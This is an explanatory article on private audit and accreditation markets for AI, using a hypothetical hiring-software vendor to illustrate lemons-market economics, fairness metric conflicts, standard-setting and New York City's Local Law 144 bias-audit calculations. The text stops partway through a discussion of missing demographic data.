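# Accreditation and audit markets for AI developers and deployers

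## What accreditation and audit markets are, and why AI might need them

In an audit market for artificial intelligence (AI), private organisations earn fees by checking whether companies that build or use AI meet stated requirements, such as fairness to job applicants or honest documentation. Some checks cover one property of one product, while others lead to accreditation, a standing approval of a whole company that the approving body can withdraw. Accounting firms, hospital accreditors and product-testing laboratories have sold comparable services for decades, whereas AI auditing is young. Several US states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but outside testers still largely need an invitation to test the most advanced models. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies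 that build those models mostly decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read.

### Hidden quality

An employer choosing software to rank job applicants can see the price, a demonstration and a brochure. But it cannot tell whether the software rejects qualified older applicants, or whether the accuracy figure in the brochure comes from data on people similar to its own applicants. The seller knows, or could find out. Applicants see even less than the employer, and a regulator sees whatever documents the seller hands over.

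Economists call this asymmetric information. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of the damage it does, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the argument with numbers. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000. Owners know which kind they have and will accept at least $1,600 for a good car and $800 for a lemon, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they offer the average value. If 40% of the cars are lemons, that average is 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, just enough to keep the good cars on sale. If half are lemons, it drops to $1,500. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers work out that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $1,000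 or less.

A developer that pays to test for bias is in the same position as the owner of the good car. The developer's brochure reads much like that of a rival that skipped the tests, and the rival can charge less.

A believable outside inspection repairs the market. The owner of a good car can then prove that it is good and sell it for between $1,600 and $2,000, so an inspection is worth buying if it costs less than $400. Autor uses a second example, about paintings, to show how the pressure to get inspected spreads. If appraisals are free, the owners of the best paintings get them. Buyers then think less of paintings without one, which pushes the owners of the next-best paintings to get theirs appraised, and so on down to the worst. But if each appraisal costs $5,000, and buyers value any painting at one and a half times what its owner does, owners who value their paintings below $10,000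 cannot recover the fee, and those paintings do not sell at all. An expensive audit could shut out small AI companies in the same way, including good ones.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality. He also warned that whoever certifies quality must be credible, and that such institutions can concentrate power. Both warnings apply to auditors.

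What happens if the inspector sometimes passes a lemon? Let L be the share of lemons on the market and f the chance that a lemon gets a pass. If every good product passes, the share of good products among those that passed is

(1 − L) / ((1 − L) + L × f).

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on this calculation. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15 per cent. Without any information about the systems, people chose lemons about as often as chance would predict, and they learned little from thirty rounds of feedback. Other groups saw an accuracy label, which read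 "high" for every good system and for a third of the lemons. These groups avoided lemons much more often. Out of a possible 300 coins for each set of ten decisions, they earned about 36 more than the uninformed groups when three systems in ten were lemons, and about 24 more when six were. When nine in ten were lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from noise, because the "high" label applied to one good system and three lemons.

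So the same imperfect audit is useful in a decent market but of little use in a bad one. The experiment tested only the buyers, though, since prices were fixed and sellers could not pressure anyone for a better label. Even buyers who could see exactly which systems were good handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions.

The car example also leaves out harm to third parties. A person who buys a bad car suffers when it breaks down, but an employer that buys unfair ranking software may not notice a problem, because the harm falls on rejected applicants, who had no part in the sale. An audit can reveal the unfairness without giving the employer a reason to care about it. Much of the demand for audits of properties like fairness therefore probably has to come from law or the threat of lawsuits.

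### Two instruments and some terms

A *developer* is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A *deployer*, such as an employer screening applicants, uses one on or for other people. A *principle*, such as fairness or transparency, is a broad requirement that does not include a way to test for it. A *criterion* is specific enough for an auditor to decide, from stated evidence, whether it is met. In an *audit*, someone outside an organisation (the *auditee*) examines it against criteria and produces a report.

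A *feature audit* examines one property of one product, such as the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women. *Accreditation* examines the organisation, including whether it tests every release, keeps records of complaints and tells customers about known faults. A company with excellent procedures may still ship a biased release, which accreditation can miss, while a feature audit can pass a fair release from a company that would not notice if the next one went wrong. Kalkar and colleagues are wary of accreditation because they think a finding should apply only to a defined version in a defined use, not to a developer or brand in general. If they are right, accreditation can be evidence of how a company works, but not of the quality of everything it sells.

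Standards bodies also use the word "accreditation" for the approval of auditors. One body accredits a certification firm, which then certifies companies. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, likewise write of "accredited oversight" when they mean that the overseers hold a licence. To avoid confusion, "accreditation" below applies only to developers and deployers, and *auditor approval* means the licensing, registering or designating of auditors. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is an auditor that a government has designated or licensed to assess AI.

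### One firm through the whole chain

An imagined firm, Fernhill, sells applicant-ranking software. Fernhill is the developer, and the employers that buy the software are deployers. Someone, such as a legislature, an agency or a standards body, has to turn "treat applicants fairly" into criteria. One criterion might be that the share of women the software recommends for interview must be at least four-fifths of the share of men, measured on the past year's applicants. Problems with vague or badly chosen criteria start at this step. The software can meet this criterion while turning down disabled applicants, whom nobody counted.

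A public agency then decides who may work as an auditor. Anyone can sell a certificate if the agency's requirements are minimal, but Fernhill may find hardly anyone to hire if they are strict. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies contract.

Fernhill picks an approved auditor and pays its fee, which is called an auditee-pays arrangement. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor that fails Fernhill may lose its business the next year. Fernhill can also shop around, so competition among auditors could improve audits or weaken them, depending on whether Fernhill wants a better method or an easier pass.

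The auditor needs records from two places. Fernhill holds the training data and test results, while the employers hold the logs of who got an interview. Either can delay the audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general asked the unemployment agency for data on its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to handle such requests, and failed to produce credible, complete and timely data. The researchers recommend that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid audit result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. Audits also go out of date, because a report on this spring's version gives little information about the autumn release.

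The worst outcome of an audit is a *false pass*, a favourable result for a firm that does not meet the criteria. How much harm it does depends on how others react to the report. Employers might refuse to buy without a pass, insurers might charge less, and a court might treat the report as evidence that Fernhill took reasonable care. If nobody reacts, the audit changes nothing and Fernhill has little reason to pay for another. A false pass does more harm when the law gives audited firms an advantage in court, called a *liability benefit*, because it could then shield Fernhill from claims by the applicants it wronged.

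A supervisor checks the auditor at the end of the chain. It can order a *back-check*, in which a second party repeats part of the examination to see whether the first auditor reported truthfully, and it can withdraw approval from auditors whose results prove unreliable. If the supervisor lacks money, expertise or the will to punish, all the earlier steps in the chain depend on trust.

### Where the idea came from

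*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first circulated in December 2019, proposed that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators and make AI companies hire one. A few months later, Clark and Hadfield joined a much larger group from AI companies, universities and research institutes in a more cautious proposal, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but the group observed that outsiders had few ways to check whether these organisations followed them. An auditor with privileged access could check such claims without making trade secrets public. The group recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits, rather than designing a market itself. It left open whether auditees, large companies or taxpayers should pay,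 and doubted that one licence could suit such a varied field.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the broadest economic case. It treats AI risk as a market failure in which companies cannot measure or price the risks of the AI they build and buy, so some avoid useful systems and others take on more danger than they realise. Four existing practices could put a price on the risk. Insurers spread it, auditors uncover information about it, large purchasers write requirements into contracts, and investors examine a company before they fund it. All four need comparable information, so the paper recommends that developers disclose the same things in the same form and that auditors verify the disclosures.

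They express the value of an AI investment to a company as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected return, σ the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary) and λ the company's aversion to risk. Suppose an employer expects to gain $100,000 from a screening tool, with a σ of $80,000 and a λ of 0.5. The tool is worth $60,000 to it. If an audit halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $80,000, and the employer should be willing to pay up to $20,000 more for an audited tool.

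This works best for risks that fall on the buyer. As Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, E measures private returns, so it includes harm to rejected applicants only if somebody makes the company pay for it. Better information also does not always encourage adoption. In their model, ignorance can make investors too timid or too bold, and an honest audit would make the overly bold ones more cautious.

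Their example of auditing is the video-call company Zoom, which was criticised for weak encryption as its use surged in the pandemic. Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group, and strengthened its encryption. The case illustrates fairly well what auditors can find, but it is weak evidence for an audit market, since bad publicity had already given Zoom a strong reason to act. They also worry about cost, citing research in which tripling compliance costs cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

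### What a market adds, and what it cannot replace

The main advantage of these markets over direct government inspection is that they can draw on private money and skill. Clark and Hadfield pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, when the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. If companies must buy oversight, engineers can earn a living by inventing better ways to provide it. The state would also have less to do, at least in theory, because it would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. But this reduces the state's work only if it can tell a good private regulator from a lax one, which takes some of the expertise it lacked to begin with.

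Self-regulation draws on companies' expertise but leaves them to judge themselves. It also lets them choose the values their systems serve, a problem that Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the democratic deficit. An outside auditor would end the self-judging, but companies would still choose the values if the industry wrote the audit criteria. Closing the democratic deficit requires a public body to set the goals.

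An encouraging precedent is the ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances, which two US government agencies run and about 1,700 manufacturers use. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, cites it as a model for a market in trustworthy AI and names credibility as a major challenge. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI, because fairness, unlike electricity use, has no agreed unit of measurement.

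Hadfield and Freedman favour IVOs but say that private overseers cannot supply minimum requirements that bind every company, rules on who pays for harm, or the power to grant and revoke an overseer's licence. Brundage and colleagues likewise called private audits a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. An auditor can measure how far Fernhill's software favours men, but legislatures and courts have to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate and what Fernhill owes the women it turned away.

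## Turning principles into criteria an auditor can test

An auditor cannot examine Fernhill's software for "fairness" or "transparency" until someone decides what to look at and what result is good enough. Nandi (2025) argues in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* that the debate on AI ethics has focused on what the principles should be and neglected how to carry them out.

### From a principle to a pass mark

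Someone first has to turn the principle into a falsifiable claim about a particular system. The claim becomes a criterion once it states exactly what has to be true. To check the criterion, the auditor needs an indicator (a fact or number to look up or measure), evidence that establishes it, and a pass mark. The table applies these steps to transparency for Fernhill, using invented details.

| Step | Transparency in Fernhill's software |
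|---|---|
| Principle | Be transparent. |
| Claim | Fernhill tells employers how often this version ranks applicants wrongly. |
| Criterion | Before buying, every employer receives a document with the source of the training data, the error rates for men and women, and the known faults. |
| Indicators | The share of buyers who received the document in time; the gap between each published error rate and the true one. |
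| Evidence | The document, dated delivery records, the test data and the code that produced the rates. |
| Pass mark | Every buyer received it before signing, and no published rate is off by more than one percentage point. |

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the audit firm BABL AI, cites an international standard for non-financial audits, under which suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criterion in the table is incomplete because it requires error rates by sex but not by age.

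A German scheme shows how much detail this work takes. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) broke values down into criteria, indicators and "observables". Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned the idea into a specification for the engineering association VDE. Each indicator is a question with graded answers from A to G. For example, an A for the origin of a system's data requires a structured datasheet that covers who collected the data and how, and how they handled it afterwards.

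A criterion for disclosure also has to specify who gets access. Under the VDE specification, documentation earns the top grade if everyone can read it and the bottom grade if nobody outside the development team can. For the software and its datasets, the top grade requires access for bodies such as regulators, watchdogs, researchers and courts. They may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but it must not stop them from publishing their conclusions.

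This does little for a rejected applicant, who wants a reason rather than a datasheet. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse: transparency (information about the system is available), explainability (people can understand how it reaches decisions) and auditability (an outsider can check it against a standard). If Fernhill showed an auditor every log but told applicants nothing, its software would be auditable but hardly transparent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats explainability as a key principle but, as Verma and colleagues note, specifies no technique for achieving it, so someone else has to write the criterion for explainability.

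The auditor must then check whether the disclosures are true. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company runs them and the auditor checks the work, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. They prefer indirect verification because it is more efficient at scale and keeps auditors from judging their own tests, though they accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Watching Fernhill repeat a calculation would catch a wrong figure, but not test data chosen to make the results look good. Their criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools therefore also require the company to describe its dataset and justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job.

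Schemes most easily leave out the pass mark. The VDE specification sets no minimum, so companies, users or governments have to decide whether, for example, a C is enough. It also combines the grades into one per principle, so a buyer who sees only a B for transparency cannot tell whether the documentation is thin or too few people are allowed to read it. New York's law requires an audit but, as Lam and colleagues point out, does not require the tool to pass. EU rules on auditing large online platforms are stricter about the form of the result, requiring the auditor to choose "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

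### Fairness needs a choice of values

The same steps work well wherever people agree on the right answer. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, breaks principles down until it reaches test data such as whether a system detected a specific vehicle, which has a definite answer. Fairness is harder, and the VDE specification largely leaves the company to decide what it means. The specification grades whether the company has committed to a definition of fairness and has metrics to track it. It lists several common metrics without choosing one, and the grade for having metrics does not depend on how well the system scores on them.

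For hiring software that either recommends an applicant or does not, fairness could mean at least three things. The software could recommend the same share of applicants from each group. It could make mistakes at the same rates in each group, turning down the same share of qualified applicants and recommending the same share of unqualified ones. Or its recommendations could be equally reliable for every group.

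A dispute over COMPAS, a score with which US courts estimate whether defendants will reoffend, made the conflict between these ideas famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had received a high-risk rating almost twice as often as comparable white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could be, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

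FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Fernhill's software, the symbols have these meanings:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software turns down.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends.

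The identity comes from counting people. Among N applicants, pN are qualified, and the software recommends (1 − FNR) × pN of them. A fraction PPV of the people it recommends are qualified and the remaining 1 − PPV are not, so multiplying the number of qualified people recommended by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of unqualified people recommended. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR.

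Suppose the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.8 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.2 in two groups, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B. Then (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. Multiplying this by the ratio of qualified to unqualified people, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B, gives false positive rates of 20 per cent and 5 per cent.

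| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share recommended | 50% | 20% |

A recommendation is equally reliable in both groups, and qualified people in both groups are equally likely to be recommended. But an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one in group B, and the share of group B that the software recommends is only two-fifths of group A's, well short of the four-fifths in Fernhill's criterion. To reach four-fifths without changing anything for group A, the software would have to recommend 400 people from group B, which has only 200 qualified applicants, so at least half of those recommendations would be wrong. Or it could recommend only 250 people from group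 A and turn down at least half of that group's qualified applicants. Better engineering cannot remove this choice while the base rates differ so much. With perfect predictions, both groups' error rates would be zero, but the software would still recommend 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, a ratio of two-fifths.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If a tool had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Which error matters most depends on the use. A false positive can deprive a defendant of their freedom, while in hiring a false negative denies a qualified person a job. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. An accreditor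 that certifies software as "fair" must therefore state which measure is equal, and between which groups.

An auditor cannot avoid choosing among fairness criteria by testing them all, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When base rates differ between groups, any two of the three broad notions of fairness (equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and equal meaning of a score) conflict for every useful score short of a perfect one. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines one of these conflicts, between equal selection rates and equal error rates. The theorem applies even when base rates are equal. It treats each criterion as a comparison of averages between two groups. Any finite list of comparisons leaves some differences unexamined, so if the groups' data differ at all, software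 can pass the whole list and fail a further criterion. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the worst failure that can remain, but not to zero.

In the proof, however, any difference in the data counts as a failure, even one that nobody would object to. So the proof rules out certifying that a system is fair in every respect, but not certifying that one specified equality holds within a stated tolerance. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is attainable, but that it reduces predictive power, and does so more when the gap in base rates is larger.

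Even the choice between subtracting and dividing selection rates can determine whether a test detects discrimination, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). If a tool selects 4 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women, the difference is two percentage points, but the women's rate is half the men's. At 60 and 50 per cent, the difference is ten points, but the ratio is 0.83, which passes a four-fifths test. The choice of data also matters. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications that differ in one trait.

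### Principles, rules and outcomes

Whoever writes the criteria also has to decide how specific to make them. A principles-based standard might require Fernhill to take reasonable steps to avoid disadvantaging any group, and leave the auditor to judge what is reasonable. A rules-based standard might list the steps, such as testing every release on at least 1,000 applicants with a named method. An outcome-based standard would set the result, such as keeping interview rates for qualified men and women within five percentage points of each other over a year, and let Fernhill choose how to achieve it.

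Accountants have long debated whether detailed rules, by reducing discretion, make companies easier to compare and leave them less room to cheat. Much of the experimental evidence suggests the opposite. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the less precise standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company's results. They also agreed with each other more, which counts against the claim that rules produce comparable accounts.

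One explanation is that a precise rule gives an excuse to anyone who only just complies with it. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues recall that after a US rule made companies show certain leases as debt on their balance sheets, heavy users of those leases switched to a kind the rule didn't cover. They also describe an experiment by Peytcheva, who asked people to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit and paid them more for "rabbit". When the picture was ambiguous, fewer people gave the better-paid answer under principles than under rules, but the type of standard made no difference when the picture was clear.

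But Hunter and colleagues found that the advantage of principles depends on people's incentives. They gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of company accounts, over half of them chief financial officers, and varied the precision of the standard and whether the incentives were short-term or long-term. Precise rules again led to more flattering accounts when incentives were short-term, but to less flattering ones when incentives were long-term.

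These findings apply only loosely to AI, since most of the participants were preparing accounts, not testing software. A sales team that needs a certificate this quarter has short-term incentives, which is a reason to prefer principles. But principles are thought to restrain people because an aggressive choice is harder to justify to auditors and regulators, and that works only if somebody is likely to demand a justification. Experienced auditors and a securities regulator scrutinise large companies' accounts. AI auditors learn largely on the job, according to Lam and colleagues, and have few settled practices to cite against a client. Fernhill could therefore end up interpreting a vague principle however it wants.

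Rules can also be gamed. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a numerical limit tends to become a target. If the law tolerates a certain amount of bias and reducing bias costs money, companies will drift towards the limit. Published tests can also leak into training data, so a model may have learned the answers before it is tested. But Lam and colleagues want criteria to be public because readers cannot otherwise interpret a result. A sensible compromise is to publish the criterion and the pass mark but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

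Outcome-based standards let companies change their methods without waiting for anyone to rewrite the rules, and they are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. But the outcome has to be measurable, and the evidence arrives only after applicants have lost out. A small employer may interview so few people in a year that random variation hides any bias. The standard must also specify which kind of equality it requires. The accounting experiments compared only more and less precise wording, so they offer no evidence on outcome-based standards.

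Fernhill seems best served by a combination of a general duty that covers new problems, a few firm rules on testing and records so that auditors have something to compare, and an outcome they can check against the employers' logs. Manheim and colleagues also lean towards principles but accept that some minimum rules are necessary.

### Who should write the criteria

Any such mixture will need frequent revision. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT went through new underlying models, began to accept images and gained an image generator. Then AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, created a kind of use that they say no internal audit had tested for. They consider one-off standards harmful because these multiply, contradict one another and stay in force after the technology has changed.

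They propose a permanent audit standards board instead, modeled partly on the FASB, the private body that sets US accounting standards and gives guidance when new questions arise. An AI board would maintain a set of principles, such as openness about training data and outside verification of a developer's commitments. It would add minimum rules, interpret them in difficult cases, and run working groups for applications such as medicine and law enforcement. It would also set standards for examining how a company develops its systems, as well as the finished product. Revising the board's standards should be quicker than passing a new law, though frequent changes would make audit results harder to compare from year to year.

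Manheim and colleagues envisage a board made up of people who build auditing systems and perform audits, with cooperation from regulators and industry, and they want people harmed by AI to have a say. Auditors bring expertise, but they also have a stake in criteria that are cheap to check or suit their own methods. The researchers concede that a board would not by itself solve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the bodies that are supposed to restrain it.

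The more basic objection is that private bodies would be deciding public values. The VDE specification shows why critics worry. Of the 17 experts it lists, nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and none for a trade union or an anti-discrimination group. Its rules of procedure did not require all interested parties to take part, yet it reserves its top grade for companies that define fairness together with the people affected. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticises the model underlying the specification for not explaining clearly how its principles were found or defined.

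Defenders of private standards reply that governments would set the outcomes and private bodies only the methods, as in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. Manheim and colleagues similarly argue that an auditor can establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted material, but that regulators and lawmakers should decide whether this is allowed. In the same way, an accountant can report that a company is insolvent without deciding what should happen to it.

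This reply works only if the government's instructions are specific. "Treat applicants fairly" doesn't specify which kind of equality counts, and so whether qualified people in group A or employers hiring from group B are worse off. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns laws to governments and standards to standards organisations, but gives academics, researchers and industry the main responsibility for assessment tools and metrics. For fairness, whoever chooses the metric also makes the value choice about which kind of equality counts. The VDE specification acknowledges, quoting the AI Ethics Impact Group, that nobody can simply deduce criteria and indicators from values, and that each level requires new normative decisions.

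Even well-intentioned auditors fill gaps in the law with their own views. New York's law required only a statistical analysis, but Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment that legislators had not approved. They thought the analysis would be unreliable without these criteria, and they may well be right.

A legislature can answer much of the objection without writing formulas. It could name the groups to compare, the kind of equality that matters for each use and the largest tolerable gap, and leave sample sizes, statistical tests and record formats to a board. If the board found that a technical choice, such as whether to measure the gap as a ratio or a difference, would change who passes the audit, it could publish the consequences and refer the decision to a public agency.

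## Auditing a single feature: the example of hiring tools in New York City

New York City partly adopted this division of labour. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to obtain a yearly "bias audit" of some hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote a rule that specifies the groups to compare and the formula for comparing them. Neither the law nor the rule sets a maximum allowed gap between groups. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first to create a system of third-party algorithm audits. Several research groups have since studied the results.

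### From scope to report

An auditor begins by fixing the scope: the version of the product, its use, the property to examine and the groups to compare. For Fernhill, the question might be whether version 4.2, when employers use it to shortlist applicants for sales jobs, recommends women about as often as men. The answer would not apply to version 5 or to nursing jobs. The auditor also has to decide whether to examine the software alone or the whole decision, including the recruiters who read its rankings.

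The auditor then obtains data or access to the software, chooses the cases to test, measures the property and judges the result against the criteria. The report should give the result, the software version, the dates of the data and anything the auditor could not examine. The conclusions the auditor may draw depend heavily on the kind of access.

Suppose Fernhill offers only black-box access, so that the auditor can submit applications and see the scores but cannot look inside the software. The auditor could submit 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a woman's first name and the other a man's. If the CVs with women's names regularly score lower, the auditor can conclude that the name is the cause, but only for these CVs and this version of the software. The auditor cannot learn from this test how high a score employers require for an interview, or whether real applicants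 resemble the invented ones. A clean result also covers only the changes the auditor tried. Software that ignores names may still mark down career breaks, which could hurt women more.

Internal records, such as training data, code and earlier test results, can explain a gap. They might show that the training data contained few women, or that Fernhill found the problem in March and released the software anyway. They also let the auditor check that the version tested is the version on sale. But records contain only what Fernhill wrote down, and a design document cannot prove how the software treats people after release. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests that lawmakers consider future laws that let auditors run whatever tests they like over a remote connection, without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

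Live-use data are the employers' logs of who applied, how they scored and who went forward. An auditor can use them to show that women fared worse than men among real applicants, but the logs alone can't explain why, since the women may have had different experience or recruiters may have overruled the software. An auditor with all three kinds of evidence could find a gap in the logs, use paired CVs to test whether the software causes it, and look for the reason in the records.

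New York's rule calls for data from live use and little else. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues report that the published audits typically do not state the auditor's level of access. Auditors outside hiring often face similar obstacles, including restricted data, disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and uncertainty about which fairness measure to use (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025).

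### What the law requires

The employer or employment agency that uses the software is responsible for making sure it has been audited, though a vendor such as Fernhill may commission an audit for its customers. The audit must be no more than a year old, and it must compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Under DCWP's rule, an independent auditor must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent.

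Auditors normally have to use data from real hiring. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant", and it requires only an explanation of where the test data came from.

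The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give the date it began using the tool, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more.

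Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool after an unfavourable audit, according to guidance from the City of New York, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The customary threshold comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination and has generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, since an employer below the threshold may have a lawful explanation and one above it can still lose a case. But a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence, so complying with Local Law 144 can increase an employer's legal risk.

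### Working out an impact ratio

For software that selects or rejects people, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose an employer uses Fernhill's software on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, just below four-fifths.

A different 200 applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio. The standard error measures how much the gap between two rates would typically vary from sample to sample by chance. For a gap of ten percentage points, it is

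√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 3 points in the women's favour to 23 points in the men's. The data fit software that treats the sexes alike and software that strongly favours men. In fact, if the software had a 35 per cent chance of selecting any applicant of either sex, samples of this size would put one sex or the other below four-fifths about a quarter of the time.

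With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is still about 0.66 to 0.85, which includes 0.8. Even a sample of 2,000 applicants is too small to show whether this software meets a four-fifths standard, so a law that adopts a pass mark also needs a rule for inconclusive results.

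Small groups make this much worse. A worked example in DCWP's rule divides 168 applicants into 14 combinations of sex and race, the largest with 20 people. Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, so their rate of 75 per cent is tied for the highest. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100 per cent, and the ratio for white women would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.40 without any change in how the software treated white women. Choosing the comparison group after seeing the data also makes the usual statistical tests unreliable and, as one auditor told Groves and colleagues, conflicts with older practice in discrimination analysis.

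The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a poor test of whether a group is large enough for a reliable ratio, because the standard error depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. The four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants and have to be included, while an auditor with data on 10,000 applicants could leave out a group of 190. The auditor must still publish the omitted group's size and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves.

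For software that gives scores, the formula replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but an employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 of them men. The official ratio is 1.00, while the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure gaps between groups across the whole range of scores.

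Then there are applicants who don't state their sex or race. If x people have not, Gerchick and colleagues obtain the lowest and highest possible selection rates for a group by assuming that all of them belong to it:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x).

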